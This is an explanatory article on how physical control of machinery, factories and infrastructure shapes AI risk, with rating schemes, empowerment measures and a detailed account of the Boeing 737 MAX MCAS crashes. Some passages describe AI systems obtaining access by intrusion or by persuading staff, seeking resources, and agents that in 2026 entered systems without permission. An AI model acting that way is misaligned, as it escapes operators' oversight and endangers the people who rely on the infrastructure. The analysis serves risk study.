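# Physical control of vehicles, factories and infrastructure as a factor in the societal risk of AI systems

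## What physical control means and how it differs from intelligence

Physical control is the practical ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to change the material world through machinery it commands. Some AI systems steer cars or run equipment in factories and waterworks. Others, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text and code, which change nothing physical until a machine or a person acts on them. The harm a system could do to a society depends both on how well it reasons and on what its commands can move, switch, build or buy.

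Physical control and intelligence are separate properties, though they are easily confused. A program that solves hard mathematics problems may have no means of opening a door. A thermostat can overheat a building even though it only applies one fixed rule.

### From a model's output to a physical effect

The computers and networks that run physical processes in plants, grids, pipelines and water works are called operational technology. NIST, the US standards institute, describes their basic unit, the control loop, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, or target, and sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker that turns a signal into a physical effect. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures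 again, and the loop repeats at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

Suppose a water company adds an AI model to set the water level in a storage tank, and the model outputs a command that would raise the level from four metres to five. The command passes through six stages and can be stopped at any of them.

1. **Output.** The model produces a number. Nothing has moved yet, and a simple range check can reject an absurd value. If the model only advises, the matter rests here until an operator accepts the advice.
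2. **Interface.** Software carries the number to the company's control server, provided that the model's account has permission to write there. With read-only access the command goes no further.
3. **Supervision.** The server displays the new set point on the operators' screens and sends it to the site. An operator can refuse or reverse it.
4. **Controller.** A small industrial computer beside the tank compares five metres with the measured four and works out how long to run the pump. Its own program can hold a maximum that no set point from above overrides.
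5. **Actuator.** The pump motor starts. Its rated power limits how fast the water can rise.
6. **Effect.** The tank fills. A separate safety system, with its own sensor and switch, can cut the power at a fixed height whatever the controller commands.

NIST calls the industrial version of that last device a safety instrumented system. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from ordinary controls so that a failure in one would not disable the other. Some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in a single product. This has practical advantages, but separation is very useful when the fault lies in the controller or in whatever commands it.

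The value of a human check depends mostly on time. An operator has a chance to notice a problem with a tank that takes an hour to fill, but a circuit breaker opens before anyone can read the screen. NIST observes that people often cannot meet the timing demands of a process, which is one reason for automating it. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn that where AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators become aware of it. They advise companies to limit such control unless a human is in the loop, to set safety thresholds, and to keep a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Even when there is time, a reviewer's approval may mean little. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026),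 a conceptual analysis of how AI failures might spread, that reviewers also need adequate information, competence and a practical ability to refuse.

CISA guidance places AI on a standard map of industrial networks, which runs from field devices at the bottom to business systems at the top. Predictive models typically work in the operational layers, where they spot anomalies or forecast maintenance. Language models typically work in the business layers, far from the valves, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The guidance favours sending data out to the AI system in a way that leaves it no standing connection back into the plant. Under that arrangement, the tank command would not get past the interface. The guidance gives no figure for how many plants follow this pattern, and its account of typical practice dates from December 2025.

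### Four things that the word "capability" can hide

*Cognitive capability* is how well a system predicts, plans, reasons and solves problems on specified tasks. A model that works out the cheapest pumping schedule for a whole city has a high level of it, even if nobody ever uses the schedule to run the pumps.

*Actuator authority* is how far, how fast and how often a system's commands can move an actuator before something else limits or overrides them. In the tank example, a controller that may run the pump for ten minutes an hour has less authority than one that may run it continuously, even if their software is identical.

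*Physical control* includes all the actuators a system commands and the things they act on. NIST describes supervisory systems that span hundreds of remote field controllers. A program at the centre of such a network might have only slight authority over each valve but still be able to empty a region's reservoirs, because it commands so many valves.

*Resource control* is command over the money, energy, materials, machines and labour needed to do or build more. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) compares a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. Neither has an actuator, but the second can place orders that warehouses and delivery vans then fulfil, up to the limit of its budget.

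Researchers do not always distinguish a system's intelligence from the control it has been given. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing software agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can execute on its own with the tools and resources it has. A model therefore gains a capability when an operator connects it to a pump, even though its reasoning has not improved. This definition is sensible for deciding which systems need strict controls, but it does not separate the contribution of reasoning from that of access. Other researchers use terms that do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has in its deployment. Some researchers grade an agent's "efficacy", its ability to perceive its environment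 and have a causal impact on it, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power.

Knowing that a system can act physically is not enough to judge its risk. Schuett proposes a legal definition of "physical interaction" as the ability to perceive the physical environment with sensors and manipulate it with effectors (actuators). The definition is clear and easy to apply, but he points out that it covers both an industrial robot and a vending machine. Their risks are very different, mostly because of differences in authority and in who or what is within reach of the moving parts.

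### Three routes to a physical effect

Most automation relies on *granted access*, which means that an operator gives the system access. For example, the water company decides that the model may write set points to the server. The written terms of the grant can differ from the system's actual permissions. A rule may forbid the model to operate the pumps while its account still has the technical permission to do so. In that case, only the technical permission determines whether the model can change the water level.

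A system has *obtained access* when it gains entry by intrusion, purchase or persuasion. It might use a stolen password, rent time on a machine, or talk an employee into widening its permissions. The limits on a system's access at the start of a deployment are therefore incomplete evidence of its limits a year later, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about access in general. They also explain why, for some objectives and in some environments, more resources could be useful to a system that does not seek them for their own sake. If a system gains new options without spending resources or losing old options, the best outcome it can reach cannot get worse, though it may not get better. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and money and can provoke a response. The result describes ideal choices, and whether any trained system would pursue resources is a separate, empirical question.

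In the *indirect* route, people act on the system's output, as when an engineer reads a model's recommendation and turns a valve by hand. Persuasion can play a part here too. The effect is indirect if the system persuades an employee to start a pump, but if the employee hands over a password and the system starts the pump, the system has obtained access. In the indirect case, a person rather than the system operates the equipment, and that person could decline to.

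These routes help clarify a dispute over whether an AI system needs a body to cause physical harm. Schuett writes that only embodied systems can directly cause physical harm. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and similar machines, likewise holds that virtual applications can cause harm, though not directly in the physical world. Sienicki and Sienicki reply to the objection that "AI has no body" by calling a robotic body one channel among several, alongside software interfaces, networks, organisations and human operators. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the system. A language model on a distant server has no body, but if it has write access to a water plant's controls, the plant's pumps could be counted as part of the system for as long as that access lasts. The claim that only embodied systems cause physical harm directly holds for the model on its own,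 but indirect harm can be as large as direct harm. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that experiments in which language models call outside programs show particular kinds of tool use under test conditions, and do not establish that such models could operate critical infrastructure reliably.

### The chance of harm and its size

For one kind of harmful action, expected harm is a product:

expected harm = probability that the action takes effect × average loss if it does

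Suppose a pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, with a loss of $2 million, and a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, with a loss of $200 million. Both failures have an expected cost of $2,000 a year. But a town might pay for the pump failure out of its ordinary budget and never recover from the dam failure, so it is useful to consider the probability and the size of the loss separately, as well as their product.

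The probability of harm depends on the chance that the system issues a harmful command and the chance that nothing stops it. Intelligence affects both, and not always in the same direction. Better prediction makes the system less likely to issue a harmful command by mistake. But if the system has a harmful goal, because a user chose it or because training produced an objective its developers did not intend, better planning makes success more likely, since a good planner finds more ways around a limit. A more intelligent system can also cause a greater loss by choosing which valve to close, and when, so that the stoppage does the most damage.

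Physical control mainly affects the size of the possible loss. If a safety switch keeps a pump from overfilling a tank by more than ten centimetres, that is the most damage the pump can cause, however intelligent the model running it is. This assumes that the switch works and that the model cannot tamper with it. Physical control also affects the probability of a loss, because each additional machine is another opportunity for error, and letting the model act directly removes a point at which a person might have refused.

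The average failure rate of a group of machines doesn't show whether they tend to fail together. If 1,000 pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given day, the expected number of stoppages is one a day, whether or not the pumps fail independently. If they do fail independently, the company repairs about one pump a day. If they all run the same software and share a single fault, all of them stop together on about one day in a thousand, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The expected harm is the same in both cases only if 1,000 simultaneous stoppages do exactly 1,000 times as much harm as one. They probably do more, because they could leave a whole city without water.

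Sienicki and Sienicki reject the kind of formula that would define risk as intelligence multiplied by physical control. Such a formula gives zero risk whenever either factor is zero, but a system without direct access to tools can still have effects through people. They instead write effective power as an unspecified function of cognitive capability, autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination, within an environment of institutions and controls. The function has no agreed scale or measured values, so it can be used as a checklist but not to measure how much each factor contributes.

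### The central question and the choice of cases

How much each factor matters depends on whether physical control is a separate factor that intelligence cannot replace or something that enough intelligence can acquire, which the definitions leave open. One view is that control over machines, energy and materials depends on things outside a system's reasoning, so a system without it stays limited however well it reasons. The other is that a sufficiently capable system could obtain whatever control it lacked, so starting without machinery would offer only temporary protection.

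Comparing systems that differ in both physical control and intelligence helps distinguish the two. The flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX followed a simple rule but could move the tail of an airliner. Robotaxis combine skilled perception with direct control of a car, and a fleet extends that control to many cars at once. Automated controls in power grids and waterworks operate equipment that whole cities need, often with modest reasoning. The software agents that entered outside computer systems in 2026 could plan and write code but had no machinery of their own. Language models that direct robots combine reasoning and movement on a small scale. Factories that could build more factories would do so on a very large scale, but they are so far only a projection.

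A single fatal accident in which a simple program played a central part is enough to refute the claim that only a highly intelligent machine can be deadly. But a handful of cases cannot show how often such accidents happen, because striking failures are documented at greater length than years of uneventful service. They also cannot separate the effect of physical control from that of intelligence, since an airliner and a software agent also differ in their regulators, their operators and the people within reach. Nor can they settle what control a far more capable system might acquire, because none of the cases involves such a system.

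## Four AI systems compared by their power to change their surroundings

Comparing AI systems that differ in both intelligence and physical control requires a way to grade them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with limited outside control, from 0 to 5 on four properties. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction. At level 0 a system does only what its user or operator dictates, and at level 5 it performs every task without oversight. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and change an environment. *Goal complexity* ranges from a single goal pursued directly to goals that an agent must split into many subgoals and balance against each other. *Generality* is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, from mastery of one game to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

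Of the four scales, efficacy is the closest to physical control. Goal complexity and generality each cover part of intelligence, which has no scale of its own, but exceptional skill at a single task barely raises a system's rating on either.

### How the efficacy levels work

An agent's efficacy level depends on two judgements, the first being how much the agent can change in its environment. An observation-only agent changes nothing. A constrained agent has minor effects, usually local and temporary. An intermediate agent makes substantial, lasting changes to its environment, and a comprehensive agent has close to full control of it.

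The second judgement is how much the environment matters to human life. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment, such as a computer game, has fixed boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on tangible objects, and some of its actions may be irreversible.

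| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The top level, E.5, is for systems such as fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure. Outside the observation-only column, each step down or to the right in the table adds exactly one level. This makes the table easy to use, but it also gives very different systems the same level. Full control of a simulation, intermediate influence through people and a minor effect on physical objects are all rated E.3, so a robot vacuum cleaner would share a level with a chatbot that substantially changed how its users ran their businesses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels as heuristics for use before deployment. They accept that the weights may need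 adjusting for particular uses and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

### The four profiles

The scheme is applied to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot with no outside tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate a browser and call other software; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
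|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo ranks first in efficacy, followed by Claude, ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo. Claude and ChatGPT tie for first in generality, with Waymo third and AlphaGo last. Waymo's system can do little besides drive, but its decisions move a vehicle among people, with persistent and often irreversible results. ChatGPT could translate, advise and write code, but it affected the world only through people who read its output.

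AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level, but its efficacy is the lowest of the four because its moves affected only the result of a game and could not change the rules.

The difference in efficacy between the two language models is harder to interpret. They have equal generality, but Claude's efficacy is one level higher, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute to its ability to operate a computer. Claude also scores higher on autonomy and goal complexity, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of tools. Rating the same model with and without tools would be a cleaner test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that such ratings could differ hugely, but they do not provide them.

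Claude's rating also shows that some actions have no proper place in the table's three environments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in a mediated environment, while noting that it can act more directly. If an agent deletes a company's files through a software interface, the environment is not mediated as they define the term, because nobody interprets the agent's output first. The files are also not tangible objects, and the company cannot be reset like a game.

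The paper's ratings are judgements about four systems chosen as illustrations, and the two language models date from 2022 and 2024. The car's ratings apply to a single vehicle, whereas the robotaxi operators discussed two sections later run whole fleets. The table shows that a system's generality and efficacy can differ in level, but not how often they do or how much harm a one-level difference represents.

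### Empowerment, a measure in bits

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that measuring a quantity called empowerment could replace some of this judgement. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) because they wanted a single rule by which an animal or a robot could tell good situations from bad ones without a separate goal for each. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person, so they proposed to measure options.

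In its simplest form, the definition is:

empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, S is the state that results, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent chooses each action. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two, which is the amount that knowing the action tells an observer about the result:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

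H(S) is the uncertainty about the resulting state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Taking the maximum means assuming that the agent varies its actions in the way that makes their effects easiest to tell apart. Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, whatever it actually does. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line, with the signal sent in place of the action and the signal received in place of the resulting state.

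In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result. Once an observer knows the action, no uncertainty remains, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, show, the formula then reduces to:

empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable states the agent can reach)

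Only distinguishable outcomes count towards empowerment, so sequences of actions that lead to the same outcome count once. In a maze that Klyubin and his co-authors used as an early illustration, an agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay put. Five moves in a row allow 3,125 sequences, but on open ground they lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. Walls lower it by putting squares out of reach.

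A dial that sets a lamp to any of 1,024 slightly different brightnesses has more settings than a switch that turns a city's electricity on or off, but the switch has a much larger effect.

- The dial can produce 1,024 states, and log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.
- The switch can produce two states, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

By this measure the lamp's dial gives ten times as much control as the switch. Describing the city in more detail does not raise the switch's score, because a record of every lift, ventilator and traffic light would still have only two possible versions, one for each position of the switch. Unreliability lowers the score, so a switch that did the opposite of what its operator intended 11% of the time would score about half a bit, even though the city would hardly be safer.

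The formula counts outcomes without weighing how much they matter. Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent gains empowerment from being able to make a flash of light that it can see, whether or not the flash is useful. This was not a defect in the original work, but it becomes a problem when people use the measure as a guide to risk.

Two other features make empowerment awkward for that purpose. In the 2005 definition, S is what the agent's own sensors register, so a controller with no reading from the grid would have zero empowerment over the city even if it could turn off the lights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe empowerment as running from 0 to 1 and count a score of at least 0.67 as comprehensive impact, but the original measure can exceed 1. Dividing each device's score by the maximum its number of settings allows would give a fraction, but the dial would then get 10/10 and the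 switch 1/1, so a lamp's dial would also count as comprehensive.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with "individual power", a measure based on a list of goals a person might have. Individual power is calculated by taking the probability that the person would attain each goal if they tried, raising each probability to a chosen exponent of at least 1, adding the results and taking the logarithm of the sum. The paper proves that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with vast influence over things irrelevant to every goal to one that would let the person attain all of them.

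Individual power removes some of the dial's advantage. The dial still scores 10 and the switch 1 if the list includes all 1,024 brightness settings as separate goals, but both score 1 if people care only whether the lamp is on or off. The measure can therefore exclude pointless options, but it cannot rank the rest by the damage they would do, because it counts "black out the city" and "turn off the lamp" equally.

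### Adding energy, coupling and what people understand

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, estimate the potential damage directly. For each "target" an AI system can affect, they imagine a human adversary taking control of the target and doing as much harm as possible. This gives a rough upper limit on the damage, and they expect almost all accidents to fall far below it. The limit is trivial for the lamp but could include deaths for the city's supply.

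Williams and Yampolskiy then rate the surrounding system in two steps. The first step draws on Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly reaches others. Williams and Yampolskiy rate coupling and complexity separately, then combine the ratings into a system accident risk of low, medium, high or catastrophic.

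The second step combines energy with the knowledge gap. Energy, whether available to the system or produced by it, is low for computers and household appliances, medium for transport and small factories, and high for nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants. The knowledge gap is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. Together the two ratings indicate how much damage the system could do and whom it might reach: operators first, then other staff and users, then bystanders, and finally future generations. A high-energy system with a small knowledge gap could do high damage to bystanders. With a large gap, the damage could be catastrophic and reach future generations.

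By these examples, AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude would be low-energy systems because they run on computers, and Waymo's cars would be medium-energy. Unlike empowerment, energy separates the cars from the other three systems for a reason related to physical harm.

The worked examples in the paper show both the value of the method and its weak points:

| Target | Worst damage | System accident risk | Rating from energy and knowledge gap |
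|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner | $200 | Medium | Low damage, reaching users |
| Posts by Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot | Lost reputation | Catastrophic | Low damage, reaching users |
| Life support run by HAL 9000, the fictional spaceship computer | Over $10 billion and four lives | High | Low damage, reaching users |

Tay controlled almost no physical energy, but it operated in a fast, densely connected social network, and users manipulated it into producing hate speech. That danger is visible in its coupling but not in its energy. HAL's life support is a more serious problem for the method. It uses little energy and relies on familiar technology, so the table gives the lowest damage rating to a system whose failure could kill the entire crew. Energy is a useful guide to harm caused by releasing it, as in a collision or an explosion, but not to harm caused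 by cutting off something people need, as in a blackout.

The maximum harm each system could cause is also uncertain. Williams and Yampolskiy describe three ways of judging a cooling system in a nuclear plant. Someone who trusts the backup would predict a lost day of production, someone who doubts it would predict the loss of the core, and someone who also doubts the containment would predict harm to millions. Even their estimate for the vacuum cleaner was too low. They report in a footnote that a similar robot became so tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor that paramedics had to free her.

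They rate the AI itself separately, including its autonomy and its potential to escape its limits. This lets them recommend precautions for simple systems too. They point out that robotic welding equipment has several layers of protection because it can injure people, however simple its controls. They started from the assumption, written in 2021, that the harm AI could do was limited to the power people put directly in its control. That is less accurate now, because software agents have since obtained access that nobody gave them.

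### A broader function with no numbers

Sienicki and Sienicki's effective power function covers more of the ways a system gains influence. Besides cognitive capability and autonomy, it includes resources, delegated authority, coordination and the controls around the system, though they leave its form open. They do not assume that every factor must be present, or that increasing any one of them raises the risk. Extra computing power, for example, might be used for monitoring.

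Some of these factors have no close equivalent in the ratings of Williams and Yampolskiy. Delegated authority distinguishes a system that recommends a blackout from one with permission to order it. Coordination covers many copies of a model making the same mistake at once without a shared plan. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that an AI need not stay active while the damage spreads. In a vulnerable system, one action, perhaps a one-bit command to a power grid, could start failures that continue by themselves.

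The function has no rule for ranking two systems. The city switch has more infrastructure behind it than the lamp dial, which is a reason to think it carries more power, but someone who disagreed could weight the factors differently without contradicting the function. The older ratings gave a definite answer about the vacuum cleaner, and an accident showed that it was wrong. An unspecified function cannot be shown wrong in this way, so the cruder ratings are more useful for comparing real systems, provided that people revise them when they fail. The longer list is better for deciding what to inspect before a deployment.

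### What incident records can and cannot add

Researchers could check all these schemes against records of actual harm. If efficacy or energy matters as much as the ratings imply, systems that score highly should cause more physical injury per hour of use.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, held 92 incidents when Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed it in 2021. They found some degree of malicious intent in eight. In three of these, people manipulated social media systems into showing or producing offensive material. Two involved hacking, and one involved a fabricated video of a public official. In the last two, the AI itself could be seen as malicious. A video game opponent exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots repeatedly undid each other's edits. The review found no malicious intent in the other 84 incidents, which suggests that accidents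 are much more common than malice, if the collection is representative.

That review sorted incidents by intent. It did not count physical injuries or separate cars and robots from chatbots, so it does not support ranking the four systems above. It also predates the wide use of language models. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on news reports, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker relies on the AI Incident Database, so both are open to the same biases in what people notice and report.

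Those biases probably differ by type of system. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian does so on a public street, at a known time, and is marked with the company's name. Someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the illness with the conversation. Accidents inside companies can also be hard to see because firms treat the blame for them as an internal matter, as Williams and Yampolskiy note. This would hide some injuries caused by factory robots, which are physically powerful.

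Suppose that cars cause 10 injuries in a year and chatbots cause 900, and that a database records 90% of the car injuries and 1% of the chatbot injuries, so that it shows nine of each. Correcting for the difference in reporting would require an independent estimate of the share of injuries that goes unreported. A fair comparison would also need a measure of use, such as kilometres driven or conversations held, and it is not obvious how many conversations should count as one kilometre.

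## The Boeing 737 MAX: a simple program that could move the tail

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Investigators traced what the program commanded and how the pilots responded almost second by second, a level of detail that incident databases rarely provide.

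MCAS applied a fixed rule that engineers had written. It was not AI, and it did not learn, plan or pursue a goal. Because it had almost no cognitive capability, it is a useful test of how much harm a system can do through physical control alone.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the old engines hung only 17 inches (43 centimetres) above the ground, which left no room for larger ones in the same place. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher up.

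The new position changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift, or stalls. On the MAX, adding power when the nose was already high pushed it higher. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires a tight, high-speed test turn in which the force on the control column must change smoothly. In this turn, MAX pilots felt the column slacken as they pulled it back. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

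Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's account of the design process draws heavily on Boeing's emails and technical documents, so it is easier to trust than the report's judgements about blame.

### How it worked

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that tilts to raise or lower the nose. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. The column moves a smaller surface, the elevator. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, the elevator can no longer counteract it.

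The version of MCAS on the two aircraft worked as follows:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack. The MAX had one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them.
2. MCAS compared the reading with a threshold. It acted only when the flaps were retracted and a pilot was flying by hand.
3. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees.
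4. A pilot could interrupt this by trimming the nose back up electrically.
5. If the reading was still too high after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS started again, usually about five seconds later on the Lion Air flight.

The last step made sense when the reading was correct, because the aircraft might still be close to a stall. But a sensor that read 21 degrees too high could still show a steep angle after the nose had dropped, so the cycle could continue indefinitely. The pilots could end it only by using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer trim or by extending the flaps.

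Such false readings were a known problem. The vanes sit outside the fuselage, where birds and boarding equipment can hit them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speeds, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were above set levels. That version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and a false angle reading alone could not have triggered it in ordinary flight.

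In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum tail movement to 2.5 degrees. The force on a tail surface grows roughly with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the surface must tilt about four times as far to have the same effect. The increase reasonably addressed the handling problem, but it also meant that a false sensor reading could cause MCAS to move the tail surface about four times as far as before.

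Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the employee who made the request knew about the redesign. Boeing says it told regulators about the expanded design many times. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators, found that Boeing had not added it to some certification documents, including the preliminary safety assessment.

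### What the safety assessment assumed

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault in which the trim motor runs by itself, and would respond within four seconds. FAA guidance supported this figure, but the regulators' panel found no studies to justify it. Aviation rules grade failures by severity, and Boeing rated an unwanted activation too low for the rules to require a second sensor.

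Boeing had some evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, one pilot, with help from a colleague, responded to a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic" because it was no longer possible to stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the severity rating, since some pilots might not react in time. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA about it.

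Engineers also raised the two weaknesses that later mattered most. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim, and another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Boeing's engineers and test pilots concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single activation.

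Simple arithmetic shows why that was wrong. Until the stabilizer reaches its mechanical stop:

net movement = number of activations × (movement per activation − movement the pilot reverses)

If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time it activates and the pilot fully reverses each movement, the stabilizer returns to where it started. If the pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer is 3 degrees out of position after three activations. If the pilot reverses none of it, the stabilizer is 5 degrees out after two. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that, after two activations without correction, the control column became too heavy to move.

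With the original limit of 0.6 degrees, it would have taken nine uncorrected activations to exceed 5 degrees. That limit would have given the pilots much more time, but it would not have capped the total movement.

### Lion Air flight 610

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigator KNKT, describes several days of faulty speed and altitude indications on the captain's display. On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read 21 degrees too high. The recommended test equipment was not available there, so the engineer used an alternative method from the manual, which did not reveal the error. The engineer also failed to record the test values.

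That evening, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on a flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches. They trimmed by hand and landed safely. The captain reported some warnings to maintenance staff, but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches. An alert for differing readings from the two sensors might have helped identify the cause, but it did not work on this aircraft.

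The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta. Both pilots were experienced, with about 6,000 and 5,200 flying hours, but neither their manuals nor their training had covered MCAS. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The faulty sensor that would trigger MCAS was also causing false alarms, which made the problem harder to diagnose. The first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, while air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings.

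The captain kept the aircraft under control for just over five minutes. Adding up the times in the flight recorder log shows that MCAS activated 21 times in this period and lowered the nose for about 96 seconds in total. The crew trimmed it back up for about two minutes. The recorded stabilizer positions stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units on the trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when MCAS next activated, less than a minute before the flight ended.

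| Seconds from that activation | MCAS trims nose down | First officer trims nose up | Trim position reached | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | – |
| 15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 53 | Until the recording ends | – | – | – |

In the first four activations, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. By the end, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board died when it hit the Java Sea.

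KNKT also examined the pilots' training records. In 2017, an assessor wrote that the captain needed to coordinate better with other crew members. Assessors had noted that the first officer had difficulty with manual flying, stall recovery and identifying the right checklist, although he eventually passed his checks. These weaknesses may help to explain the last minute of the flight, but the crew also lacked the advice that the off-duty pilot had given the night before. KNKT listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT concluded that Boeing was the catalyst, but that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors.

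### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash the FAA issued an emergency directive and Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, but the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 a MAX took off from Addis Ababa with no known technical problems. Its left sensor soon began to give false readings, and MCAS activated four times. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew reported a flight control problem to air traffic control, and controllers lost contact shortly afterwards. The aircraft hit the ground at high speed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

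The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, including 103 on the MAX, but had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. The first officer had 207 hours on 737s.

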